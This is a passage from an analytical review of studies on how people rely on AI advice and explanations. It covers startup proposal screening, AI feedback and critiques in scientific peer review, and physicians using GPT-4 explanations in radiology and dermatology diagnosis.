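| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

People with AI advice chose better by this measure, whether or not they saw reasons. The 2024 paper also states that advice alone beat advice with reasons. Advice alone did better on three of the four ratings, but the largest difference, about 0.07 with a standard error of roughly 0.05, is too small to show that the two conditions differ.

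The 2025 abstract matches this table more closely. It states that evaluators in both AI conditions outperformed those screening unaided, and that adding reasons did not improve on advice alone. Boussioux gave the same interpretation in an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* and added that AI did not speed up the screening.

The latest version, from August 2026, is less favorable to giving reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the new version's finding that recommendations alone improve decision quality over unaided screening, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance."

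The change probably comes from using a different standard to judge decisions. According to Okoone, the new version compares each decision with the view of four experts and classifies it as correct, a false positive (passing a proposal the experts would reject) or a false negative (rejecting one they would pass). The number of participants and the overall agreement rates are the same as in 2024, so the new version looks like a reanalysis of the same experiment.

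The two measures can give different results because they weight borderline proposals differently. If the experts consider a proposal just good enough to advance, rejecting it barely affects a comparison of average ratings but counts as a full error when each decision is scored as either right or wrong.

The result also depends on how many proposals the experts would pass. Imagine 1,000 screenings spread evenly over the 48 proposals. About 354 would concern the 17 that the AI rejected on subjective criteria, and the reasons would lead to about 41 more rejections among them. If a share *q* of those 41 deserved to advance, the number of correct decisions changes by

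41(1 − *q*) − 41*q* = 41(1 − 2*q*)

With the AI reasons, screeners make about 20 more correct decisions at *q* = 0.25 and about 20 fewer at *q* = 0.75. At *q* = 0.5, the reasons don't change accuracy, even though they lead screeners to reject about 20 more good proposals. The same screeners would therefore appear less accurate if the panel judged more proposals to be good.

Okoone writes that adding reasons "removed that improvement", a stronger claim than the sentence Wright quotes. One condition can clearly beat unaided screening while another fails to, even if the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. To show that reasons did harm overall, the researchers would need to compare the two AI conditions directly. Wright gives more specific evidence that reasons increased one kind of error, reporting that they led people to follow the AI's rejections disproportionately,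 "substantially increasing false negatives".

### Productive overrides

The researchers call an override productive when a person recognizes that a recommendation is wrong and does not follow it. They argue that the AI's reasons suppress such overrides because people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says that when the AI rejected a proposal that experts had rated highly, people who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also saw its reasons did so about 40% of the time. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of overreliance, because it covers only cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

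The 40-point fall in overrides probably rests on very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that the AI rejected, giving reasons lowered the override rate by about 5 points, from 40% to 35%. A 40-point fall on some of them fits that average only if there were about four such proposals, unless reasons made people override more often on the rest. Around 20 people judged each proposal in each condition, so the figures are a reasonable measure of what happened to those few proposals but a weak basis for predicting what would happen to other proposals.

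A high rate of productive overrides doesn't prove that people were checking, either. Screeners without advice passed 68% of the proposals they saw. Somebody who ignored the AI and passed every proposal would override every wrong rejection, and so get a perfect score on this measure without screening anything. The rate needs to appear beside the share of correct rejections that people overrode.

The 2024 paper used mouse clicks as direct evidence of checking, which the researchers recorded for about two thirds of the decisions. They conclude that people who engaged more with a proposal were more likely to override the AI's objective rejections, especially when they had seen its reasons. Their regression doesn't quite show this. Nearly tripling the number of clicks went with a 39-point lower chance of passing such a proposal among people without advice, and an 11-point lower chance among people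 with reasons. So even with reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to agree with the AI and reject the proposal, though the link was weaker. Clicks are also a crude measure of thought, and people may click more because they already have doubts.

The time limit is better support for the idea that screeners relied on the AI's reasons instead of checking proposals themselves. Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. GPT-4 gave around 200 words of reasons per criterion, or about 1,000 words for all five, which would take four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Yet screeners who were given reasons took no longer to decide than the others. Any time they spent reading the AI's text must have reduced the time they spent reading the application or thinking about it.

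This also limits how far the result applies. An engineer with an afternoon to review a specification has time to read both the document and the AI's reasons. Okoone reports that the researchers want to study later stages of evaluation, where people have fewer proposals, more information and more reason to verify the AI's output.

### What a wrong rejection costs

The calculation with 41 extra rejections treated both kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. If rejecting a good proposal is *k* times as costly as passing a bad one, the extra rejections are worthwhile only when

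*q* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 3, fewer than a quarter of the rejected proposals can be good ones. A funder looking for rare successes might set *k* much higher. MIT Solve has some reason to do so at the first stage, because outside judges can still reject a weak proposal later, but no one reads a rejected proposal again.

But passing too many applications is also a problem. MIT Solve usually has to remove about half of them at this stage, and screeners without AI advice removed only 32%. Those given advice alone removed 38%, and those also given reasons removed 43%. The extra strictness would have been welcome if the AI's reasons had made people stricter about the right proposals. Okoone reports that the researchers think reasons could support suitably cautious decisions in fraud detection or compliance work, where a reviewer may want to stop anything suspicious.

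MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently and discuss it if they disagree, so one person's mistake needn't be final. The experiment left out this safeguard, which would weaken if both people had read the same AI argument.

These findings don't establish that the AI's reasons led to the loss of a good invention. The expert panel's ratings are a reasonable reference for measuring overreliance, because they show where people who looked more carefully disagreed with the AI, but they don't show which ventures later succeeded. According to the 2025 abstract, reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. The expert ratings can't test this, because experts can rate conventional proposals highly and be wary of unfamiliar ideas themselves. A test would require following the ventures for years, including the rejected ones.

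*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding AI reasons when people screen ideas. That seems sensible for quick, subjective decisions like these, because the reasons increased agreement with the AI without measurably improving quality. But it doesn't justify giving screeners only an unexplained "reject", since the people who did well with advice alone could see which criteria the AI had marked as failed and had to work out for themselves whether it was right.

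## AI suggestions and critiques in scientific peer review

MIT Solve's screeners had two and a half minutes for each proposal, and many of them were students. Scientific peer reviewers usually have weeks, and they work in or near the paper's field. Each reviewer lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, often with a score, and an editor or conference chair uses several of these reviews to decide whether to publish it. Peer review is therefore a good place to look for evidence that time and expertise protect people from overreliance.

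In peer review, an AI model can comment on a review that a person has already written, or it can criticize the paper itself. Commenting on a finished review should be safer, because the reviewer has already assessed the paper independently.

### Comments on a finished review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tested AI feedback on reviews of its 2025 submissions. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe the trial, which covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. They randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared it with the paper and posted suggestions about individual comments. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper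 already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions. The reviewer knew that a language model had written them and could ignore them.

The system called the model five times to produce each set of suggestions. Two calls drafted suggestions separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked that each suggestion contained more than praise for the reviewer, addressed the reviewer rather than the paper's authors, added something to the original comment, and had the right format. If the suggestions failed, the system tried once more. After a second failure, which happened for 829 reviews, it posted nothing.

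A suggestion could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about the paper. The fourth call included instructions to check every quotation and factual claim, which probably removed some errors, but it used the same model that had drafted the suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues don't report how many of the 69,836 suggestions that reached reviewers were wrong.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
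|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,364 | 22,467 selected, 18,946 received feedback |
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average growth of a review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Average length of authors' reply to a review | 807 words | 855 words |
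| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The paper's abstract lists more than 20,000 reviews with feedback, which is closer to the number selected. Most of the selected reviews that received no feedback were ones the AI had rated as good enough already. Leaving them out makes the comparison of update rates slightly less random than it looks. But even if nobody updated any of them, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, 13 percentage points above the control group, so the feedback clearly led people to revise.

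The most quoted result is that updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. This average includes only reviewers who chose to revise, who tended to have submitted early and may already have been more conscientious. In the randomized comparison, the difference was 14 words, averaged over everyone in the feedback group.

The feedback had little effect on verdicts. Reviewers who received it were slightly more likely to change a score, but average scores moved no more than in the control group, and the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. The system was designed to improve wording, so a small effect on verdicts is desirable. The model never saw the scores and had instructions not to comment on them.

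### What reviewers adopted

Thakkar and colleagues had Claude count adopted suggestions by comparing each revised review with the original and the feedback. The count was 12,222, about two thirds of the suggestions sent to reviewers who revised, but less than 18% of all suggestions. People ignore most suggestions when accepting one takes more effort than ignoring it. ICLR reviewers had to reopen and rewrite their reviews to adopt a suggestion, while the developers who started from AI-written code reviews had to act only to delete a comment, and they kept 81% of the issues GPT-4 raised.

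*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Forty of those surveyed said they had intended to revise their reviews, and 29 (57%) said they had done so. That is more than twice the rate in the trial, so the sample overrepresents people who took the feedback seriously.

Of the 19 reviewers who described their revisions, nine had added explanations or examples, six had clarified their wording and five had made their requests more concrete. One mentioned "some language changes, but not my decisions". Eleven others explained why they had not revised their reviews. Most thought their comments were already clear or the suggestions were of little use, though one said it might have been laziness. Reviewers seem to have decided whether to revise mainly by judging whether their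 comments needed more work, which they could do without reopening the paper.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (rank correlation −0.30). They may have written better reviews initially or been less willing to take advice. Because Chen and colleagues tested several background factors, a single modest correlation could also be due to chance.

Three revisions that Thakkar and colleagues print in full show how differently reviewers can adopt AI feedback. One reviewer had complained that a paper's theorems needed a strong assumption. When the AI asked why that was a problem, the reviewer used their own expertise to revise the comment, citing two earlier papers, acknowledging that the authors had explained when the assumption holds, and turning the complaint into a suggestion for future work.

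Another reviewer objected that a method was tested only on classifying images. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word. The questions are sensible, but the authors had to answer them as if an expert had thought of them.

In the third case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The AI pointed out that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2. The reviewer then replaced the question with one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which was still a request for more results.

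Adoption does not show that a suggestion was correct or that it made the review more accurate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes a method is not new, and the AI asks her to name the closest earlier work. If she searches properly, she may find nothing similar and withdraw the criticism. If she is in a hurry, she may name two loosely related papers, which will make her mistaken criticism look better supported. Either revision could count as adopting the suggestion. The trial did not measure how many mistaken criticisms reviewers withdrew or how many they made more convincing.

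### Longer reviews and better reviews

Some evidence suggests that the revised reviews were better. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without being told which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose reviews that had received three or four suggestions and in which the reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them, so the result applies to reviewers who followed most of the AI's advice.

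The researchers could presumably see which version was longer, and people reward length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues demonstrated this at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten reviews of 200 to 300 words to between 600 and 850 words by repeating instructions and copying the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either a short or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. Raters also gave the padded reviews higher marks for constructiveness, coverage, understanding and substantiation, none of which the padding could have improved.

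The preference for longer reviews probably doesn't explain the whole ICLR result. The padding added roughly 475 words and raised scores by 0.56 points. If the effect were proportional to length, 80 extra words would add about a tenth of a point. The ICLR reviewers were also adding content rather than filler. But when someone has to choose between two nearly identical reviews, even a slight preference for the longer one could determine which they pick. A fairer test would use revisions of similar length that reviewers in the control group made on their own.

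Even a perfectly fair comparison of clarity would not show whether the criticisms were true, because a false criticism can become clearer, more specific and more polite while remaining false. The longer replies from authors don't show this either, since a longer review gives authors more to answer whether or not its criticisms are true.

### Criticisms of the paper itself

Experts can check an AI's criticisms of a paper. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' published reviews, and the others came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read the same early manuscripts as the human reviewers, along with any supplementary files and code, and each could make up to five criticisms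 per paper.

The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. They presumably knew which reviews were AI-written, since Kim and colleagues asked them to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones.

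| | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Average significance (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong or unclear more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. The models were limited to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it seems more likely to have helped the AI on these percentages, because a reviewer who can make only five criticisms will leave out the typos.

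An error rate of 14% to 18% per criticism means that anyone who uses these reviews will meet a bad criticism regularly. If a review contains four criticisms and each has a 16% chance of being wrong or unclear, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

so about half of all reviews would contain one, assuming that errors occur independently.

Experts sometimes disagree about which criticisms are correct. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, and the two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Kappa was only 0.28, although it tends to be low when nearly every item falls into one category, as here. The scientists disagreed with each other about as often as they called an AI criticism wrong, so a single expert's judgement of a particular criticism is not a very reliable reference.

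Some errors in AI reviews are easy to check. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a calibration procedure that dealt with it. Because the bias is real and the criticism included a genuine quotation from the paper, a reviewer who knew about the bias might well find the complaint convincing and repeat it. She could find the calibration by reading the methods. In their written comments on the AI reviews, the scientists reported 37 mistakes of this kind, in which the AI said something was missing that was in the paper.

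They complained even more often, 54 times, that the AI didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The details were missing, but the scientist who judged the criticism explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it with this kind of paper. Checking the paper would only confirm the criticism. A reviewer has to know the field to reject the criticism, and overstretched conferences sometimes assign papers to people who don't know the field well.

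Reviewers who ignored the AI would also miss some correct criticisms. About 26% of its criticisms matched none raised by a human reviewer, and 81.8% of those were correct. The models also read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long. In that case, GPT-5.2 had found that a paper's equations, algorithm and code did not make clear which version of its central method it used.

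### When several models agree

A reviewer who doubts an AI's criticism might ask a second model. But different models often produce the same criticisms, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the criticism is right than she may think.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Two criticisms matched if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. For two AI reviewers, 21.0% of the possible pairs matched, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. (Elsewhere in the paper the figures are 20.9% and 3.4%.)

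These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms, so their meaning depends on the number of criticisms in each review. Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each form around 18 pairs, so 21.0% is nearly four matches. Two human reviews with about nine criticisms each form around 77 pairs, so 3.1% is between two and three matches. Two AI reviewers therefore make mostly the same points, while two human reviewers share only about a quarter of theirs.

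*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by measuring how closely the text of different reviews matched. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, the average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper was 0.882, compared with 0.811 between human reviews, where 1 is the maximum. Some of the AI's questions used stock phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

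In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, some of them versions of the same model. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All eleven together found 93, which Litvak takes as a sign that different models catch different errors.

The length of the lists probably explains much of the difference. The models in Kim and colleagues' study could make only five criticisms and may have given the most obvious ones. Litvak's systems made about 13 to 70 comments per paper, so their comments could differ more. Two short AI critiques are therefore likely to repeat each other, while combining two long ones may well give a reviewer new criticisms.

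Even in Litvak's experiment, the systems were far from independent. If they had missed errors independently, every error would almost certainly have been found by at least one system. Instead, all eleven systems missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the information about preregistration (a public plan of the analysis made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. None of the systems flagged either deletion, though without this information readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

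Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked, but no human reviewers took part, so we can't compare them with the systems. The planted errors may differ from those in real papers. Litvak used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the matches. The systems date from March to June 2026, and newer models may find more errors.

The experiment also gives an idea of how much work a thorough AI critique creates. The best version of GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Even if each of its 71 catches took a separate comment, about 440 comments would remain, or 44 per paper. Some must have identified real faults in the original papers, and others must have been wrong. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong, and a reviewer would have to check them herself.

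### What authors and reviewers thought

The largest real-world use of AI critiques so far was at AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the main review process received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors and program committee members submitted 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews.

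Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and include unhelpful suggestions.

Goldberg and colleagues' study gives some reason for caution about these ratings. Besides favoring longer reviews, authors in that study rated reviews that recommended accepting their papers an average of 4.65 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for reviews that recommended rejection. The human reviewers at AAAI-26 had to recommend rejecting many papers, while the AI never recommended rejection. The AI's advantage was indeed larger among authors than among committee members. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were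 accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

Only 13.8% of responses from committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This is mildly reassuring, but people don't always notice what has influenced them, and the 13.8% could include both members whom the AI corrected and members whom it misled. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. Giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers would have shown whether they affected scores and decisions.

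The committee members seemed aware that the AI left things out. In 49.4% of their responses, they agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and they disagreed in only 14.0%. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers, each with a planted fault. It found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a single request to the same model. For faults that affected a paper's significance, the intermediate stage that looked for them found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the system dropped some correct findings when it shortened its notes into a readable review.

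In a smaller experiment, Livaudais and Iourovitski tested whether people write better reviews with AI than without it (*AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*). They collected reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning in 2024. Sixty people wrote reviews, and 73 others rated the quality of human, AI and combined reviews from 0 to 5. Reviews by people working with GPT-4 scored 3.9, compared with 3.3 for people alone and 3.1 for GPT-4 alone.

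People and AI may be making up for each other's weaknesses here, but the scores don't establish this. The raters scored general quality, not whether the criticisms were true, and combined reviews are likely to be longer. Expectations also affected the scores. Raters who knew that AI might be involved gave an average of 3.0, while those who didn't gave 3.7. That gap is larger than the one between people with and without GPT-4. The highest score, 4.2, went to people working with Symby, a tool made by the authors' company.

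### Four reviewers and one critique

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly because their mistakes tend to differ. If every reviewer reads the same AI critique first, their mistakes may become more alike. Suppose *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. Their average score is then only as accurate as the average of

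*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Four reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. The editor would see four similar scores and feel more confident than before, although the scores contained less information.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, using a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 after reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. On ICLR's scale, a 3 recommends rejection, a 5 and a 6 are just below and just above the acceptance threshold, and an 8 recommends acceptance. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper but gave no score. Four new reviewers then read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

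Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the reviewers near the middle of the scale by listing many strengths and weaknesses, which is plausible, but a test with four people and one paper can't establish it. The original reviewers were different people, and their scores date from after the authors had replied to their criticisms, an exchange the new reviewers never saw. The study also had no group of new reviewers who worked without the critique, and four people might agree on a borderline paper by chance.

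Two of the four reviewers never opened the paper. They gave it a 5 and a 6, while the two who opened it both gave it a 5. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the procedure improved their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought the procedure made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

When the researchers separately prompted the model for the score its critique implied, it gave an 8, so the reviewers had not simply adopted the model's assessment. A critique can therefore make reviewers agree with each other without making them agree with the AI, perhaps by determining which strengths and weaknesses they weigh. If so, leaving the AI's score out of the critique would not keep their judgments independent, but giving the critique to only one reviewer might.

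### Whether reviewers catch false criticisms

None of these studies tests whether reviewers notice when an AI's criticism of a paper is false. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study were asked to look for errors in each criticism, whereas a reviewer at work has to judge the whole paper and may check an AI's criticism only if it seems odd.

The criticisms that those scientists judged would suit an experiment. Researchers could give some reviewers an AI critique that includes one criticism two experts had independently called incorrect and omits one serious fault the experts had confirmed. They could then count how often reviewers with and without the critique made the false criticism and found the omitted fault. Comparing false complaints that content is missing with complaints that misjudge a field's customs would also show whether reviewers catch errors they can look up more often than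 those that require knowledge of the field.

Authors can sometimes correct a false criticism, since they know their paper best and have a strong incentive to object. But to do so, they must be able to reply before the decision. At AAAI-26, senior committee members could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers to reject in the first phase, and authors could respond only if their papers reached the second phase.

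## Physicians diagnosing with AI explanations: two trials that disagree

Medicine provides a cleaner test than peer review of whether experts catch an AI's errors, because a published case usually has a known diagnosis and researchers can tell whether a doctor was right to follow the AI's advice. Several trials have also given some doctors the AI's reasons and others little more than its conclusion. These trials test expert judgement rather than document editing. The doctors only had to name a disease, while the physicians who edited draft replies to patients also had to notice what the drafts left out.

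Two trials published in 2026 had seemingly opposite results. Radiologists did best when GPT-4 explained its diagnosis step by step, while primary care physicians diagnosing skin diseases did best with a prediction and no explanation.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, typed in a diagnosis for each case without a list of options.

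Twenty-four of the doctors worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output for the same case in one of three formats: a standard answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. In the last four rows of the table, a doctor counts as having followed a diagnosis if she gave the same one.

| | Standard | Ranked list | Step by step |
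|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (80% anywhere on the list) | 80% |
| Doctors' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed: right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed: right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed: wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
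| Followed: wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly beat working without AI. It also beat the standard output by 7.2 points, although the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2. Many of the standard answers included a brief rationale, so the trial partly compares short explanations with long ones, even though the abstract describes the standard output as a diagnosis without an explanation.

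Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures mostly point to a different cause.

### Better advice or better checking

GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when prompted to explain its diagnosis step by step, compared with 15 under the standard prompt. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and tumors in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step output named a melanoma of the eye that had spread, while the ranked list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and didn't include melanoma. A radiologist who saw the step-by-step output for this patient therefore had a better diagnosis as well as more reasons for it.

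The step-by-step reasons did not appear to help doctors catch errors. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, doctors followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the standard output.

One can go further, because the published percentages imply how many cases lie behind each row of the table. Putting the rows together, radiologists followed 88.9% of right diagnoses with the standard output and 92.4% with step-by-step reasons. Multiplying by GPT-4's accuracy gives the share of all answers in which a doctor was right and agreed with the model:

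standard: 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667

step by step: 0.80 × 0.924 = 0.739

The difference is 7.2 points, the entire advantage of the step-by-step format over the standard one. Doctors in both groups gave about the same number of correct answers on cases that GPT-4 got wrong. GPT-4 made one fewer error with step-by-step prompting, so doctors in that group may have solved a slightly larger share of the cases it got wrong, but this can't account for much.

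Rejecting a wrong diagnosis was also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists who were given step-by-step reasons overrode the model's wrong diagnoses in 64 of 92 judgements. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of doctors, which is possible only if fewer than 28 of those 64 overrides ended in a fully correct diagnosis. An override counts as appropriate caution in the adherence figures even if the patient still received the wrong diagnosis.

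*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a pattern that fits these results, the "blind-adherence paradox," in which people become more accurate just by following a mostly correct AI more often. In the paper's experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but did not significantly change how often they overrode incorrect advice.

The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the explanations were correct. In the step-by-step group, they followed the model's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. By the same arithmetic, about half of the correct diagnoses came with a faulty explanation. A radiologist who recognizes a disease may reasonably ignore the model's explanation, but then the explanation isn't helping her judge the diagnosis.

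An earlier experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), did find that faulty explanations matter. In it, 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice. Inaccurate explanations of correct advice made them perform worse, and correct explanations of incorrect advice misled them into agreeing with it. A true observation that supports a false conclusion is probably the hardest kind of explanation to reject, because a doctor who checks the observation will find it true. The radiology trial couldn't test this because GPT-4's step-by-step output never combined a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis.

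The ranked list did worst, with doctors following 80.0% of wrong diagnoses that had wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set and discourage doctors from considering others, much as a list of AI comments may have narrowed developers' search for bugs. The 80.0% figure needs some caution because the paper describes it as the rate at which doctors gave the list's first diagnosis, but the published percentages for this group only produce whole numbers of answers if 16 lists count as right. Sixteen lists had the correct diagnosis in any position, and only 13 had it first. If "following" meant giving any of the five diagnoses, a high rate is less surprising.

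### The researchers' adjustment for accuracy

To test whether the step-by-step group simply had better advice, Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the standard output (*P* = 0.016). This is decent evidence that the format helped beyond making GPT-4 more accurate. It doesn't show that doctors caught more errors, because the regression would give the same result if they had only become more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

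The researchers also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, doctors were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without AI. The benefit of step-by-step reasons was no longer significant. The researchers argue that this comparison excludes the cases in which AI support made the largest difference.

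That is a fair reply. Judging by the percentages, only 8 of the 20 cases seem to have remained. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors in either direction.

A third adjustment, for decision time, the length of the AI's output and the length of the doctors' answers, cut the advantage over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the advantage over the standard output to 2.5. It may have cut too much, because the format largely determines the length of the output. But the 12.2 points shouldn't be attributed to reasons alone. The researchers also acknowledge that one group may have had better diagnosticians by chance, since each group had about 24 radiologists and their skill wasn't tested beforehand.

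### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

The dermatology trial avoided the radiology trial's main problem because its explanations couldn't make the advice more accurate. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate image classifier to make every AI diagnosis. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, only wrote reasons for the classifier's diagnoses, whether they were right or wrong. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the preprint in August 2026.

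Participants saw the classifier's prediction in one of four ways: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, with similar images, or with GPT-4V's written reasons. The 623 lay people had to decide whether a mole was melanoma. Each saw 12 images, 10 of which the classifier got right. The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diseases from a photograph alone. The classifier was right on about 79% of their images.

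| Change in accuracy with AI, in points | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Lay people, AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Lay people, all images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| Physicians, all images | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |

Written reasons helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Overall they came out ahead because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If lay people responded in the same way to a worse classifier, written reasons would beat a bare prediction only while its accuracy *p* satisfied

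4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*)

which means that it would have to be right more than about 58% of the time.

In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Lay people had just learned from the study's tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign, so they could see it in the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. When the classifier was right and dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, lay people also gained more from written reasons than from the other explanations.

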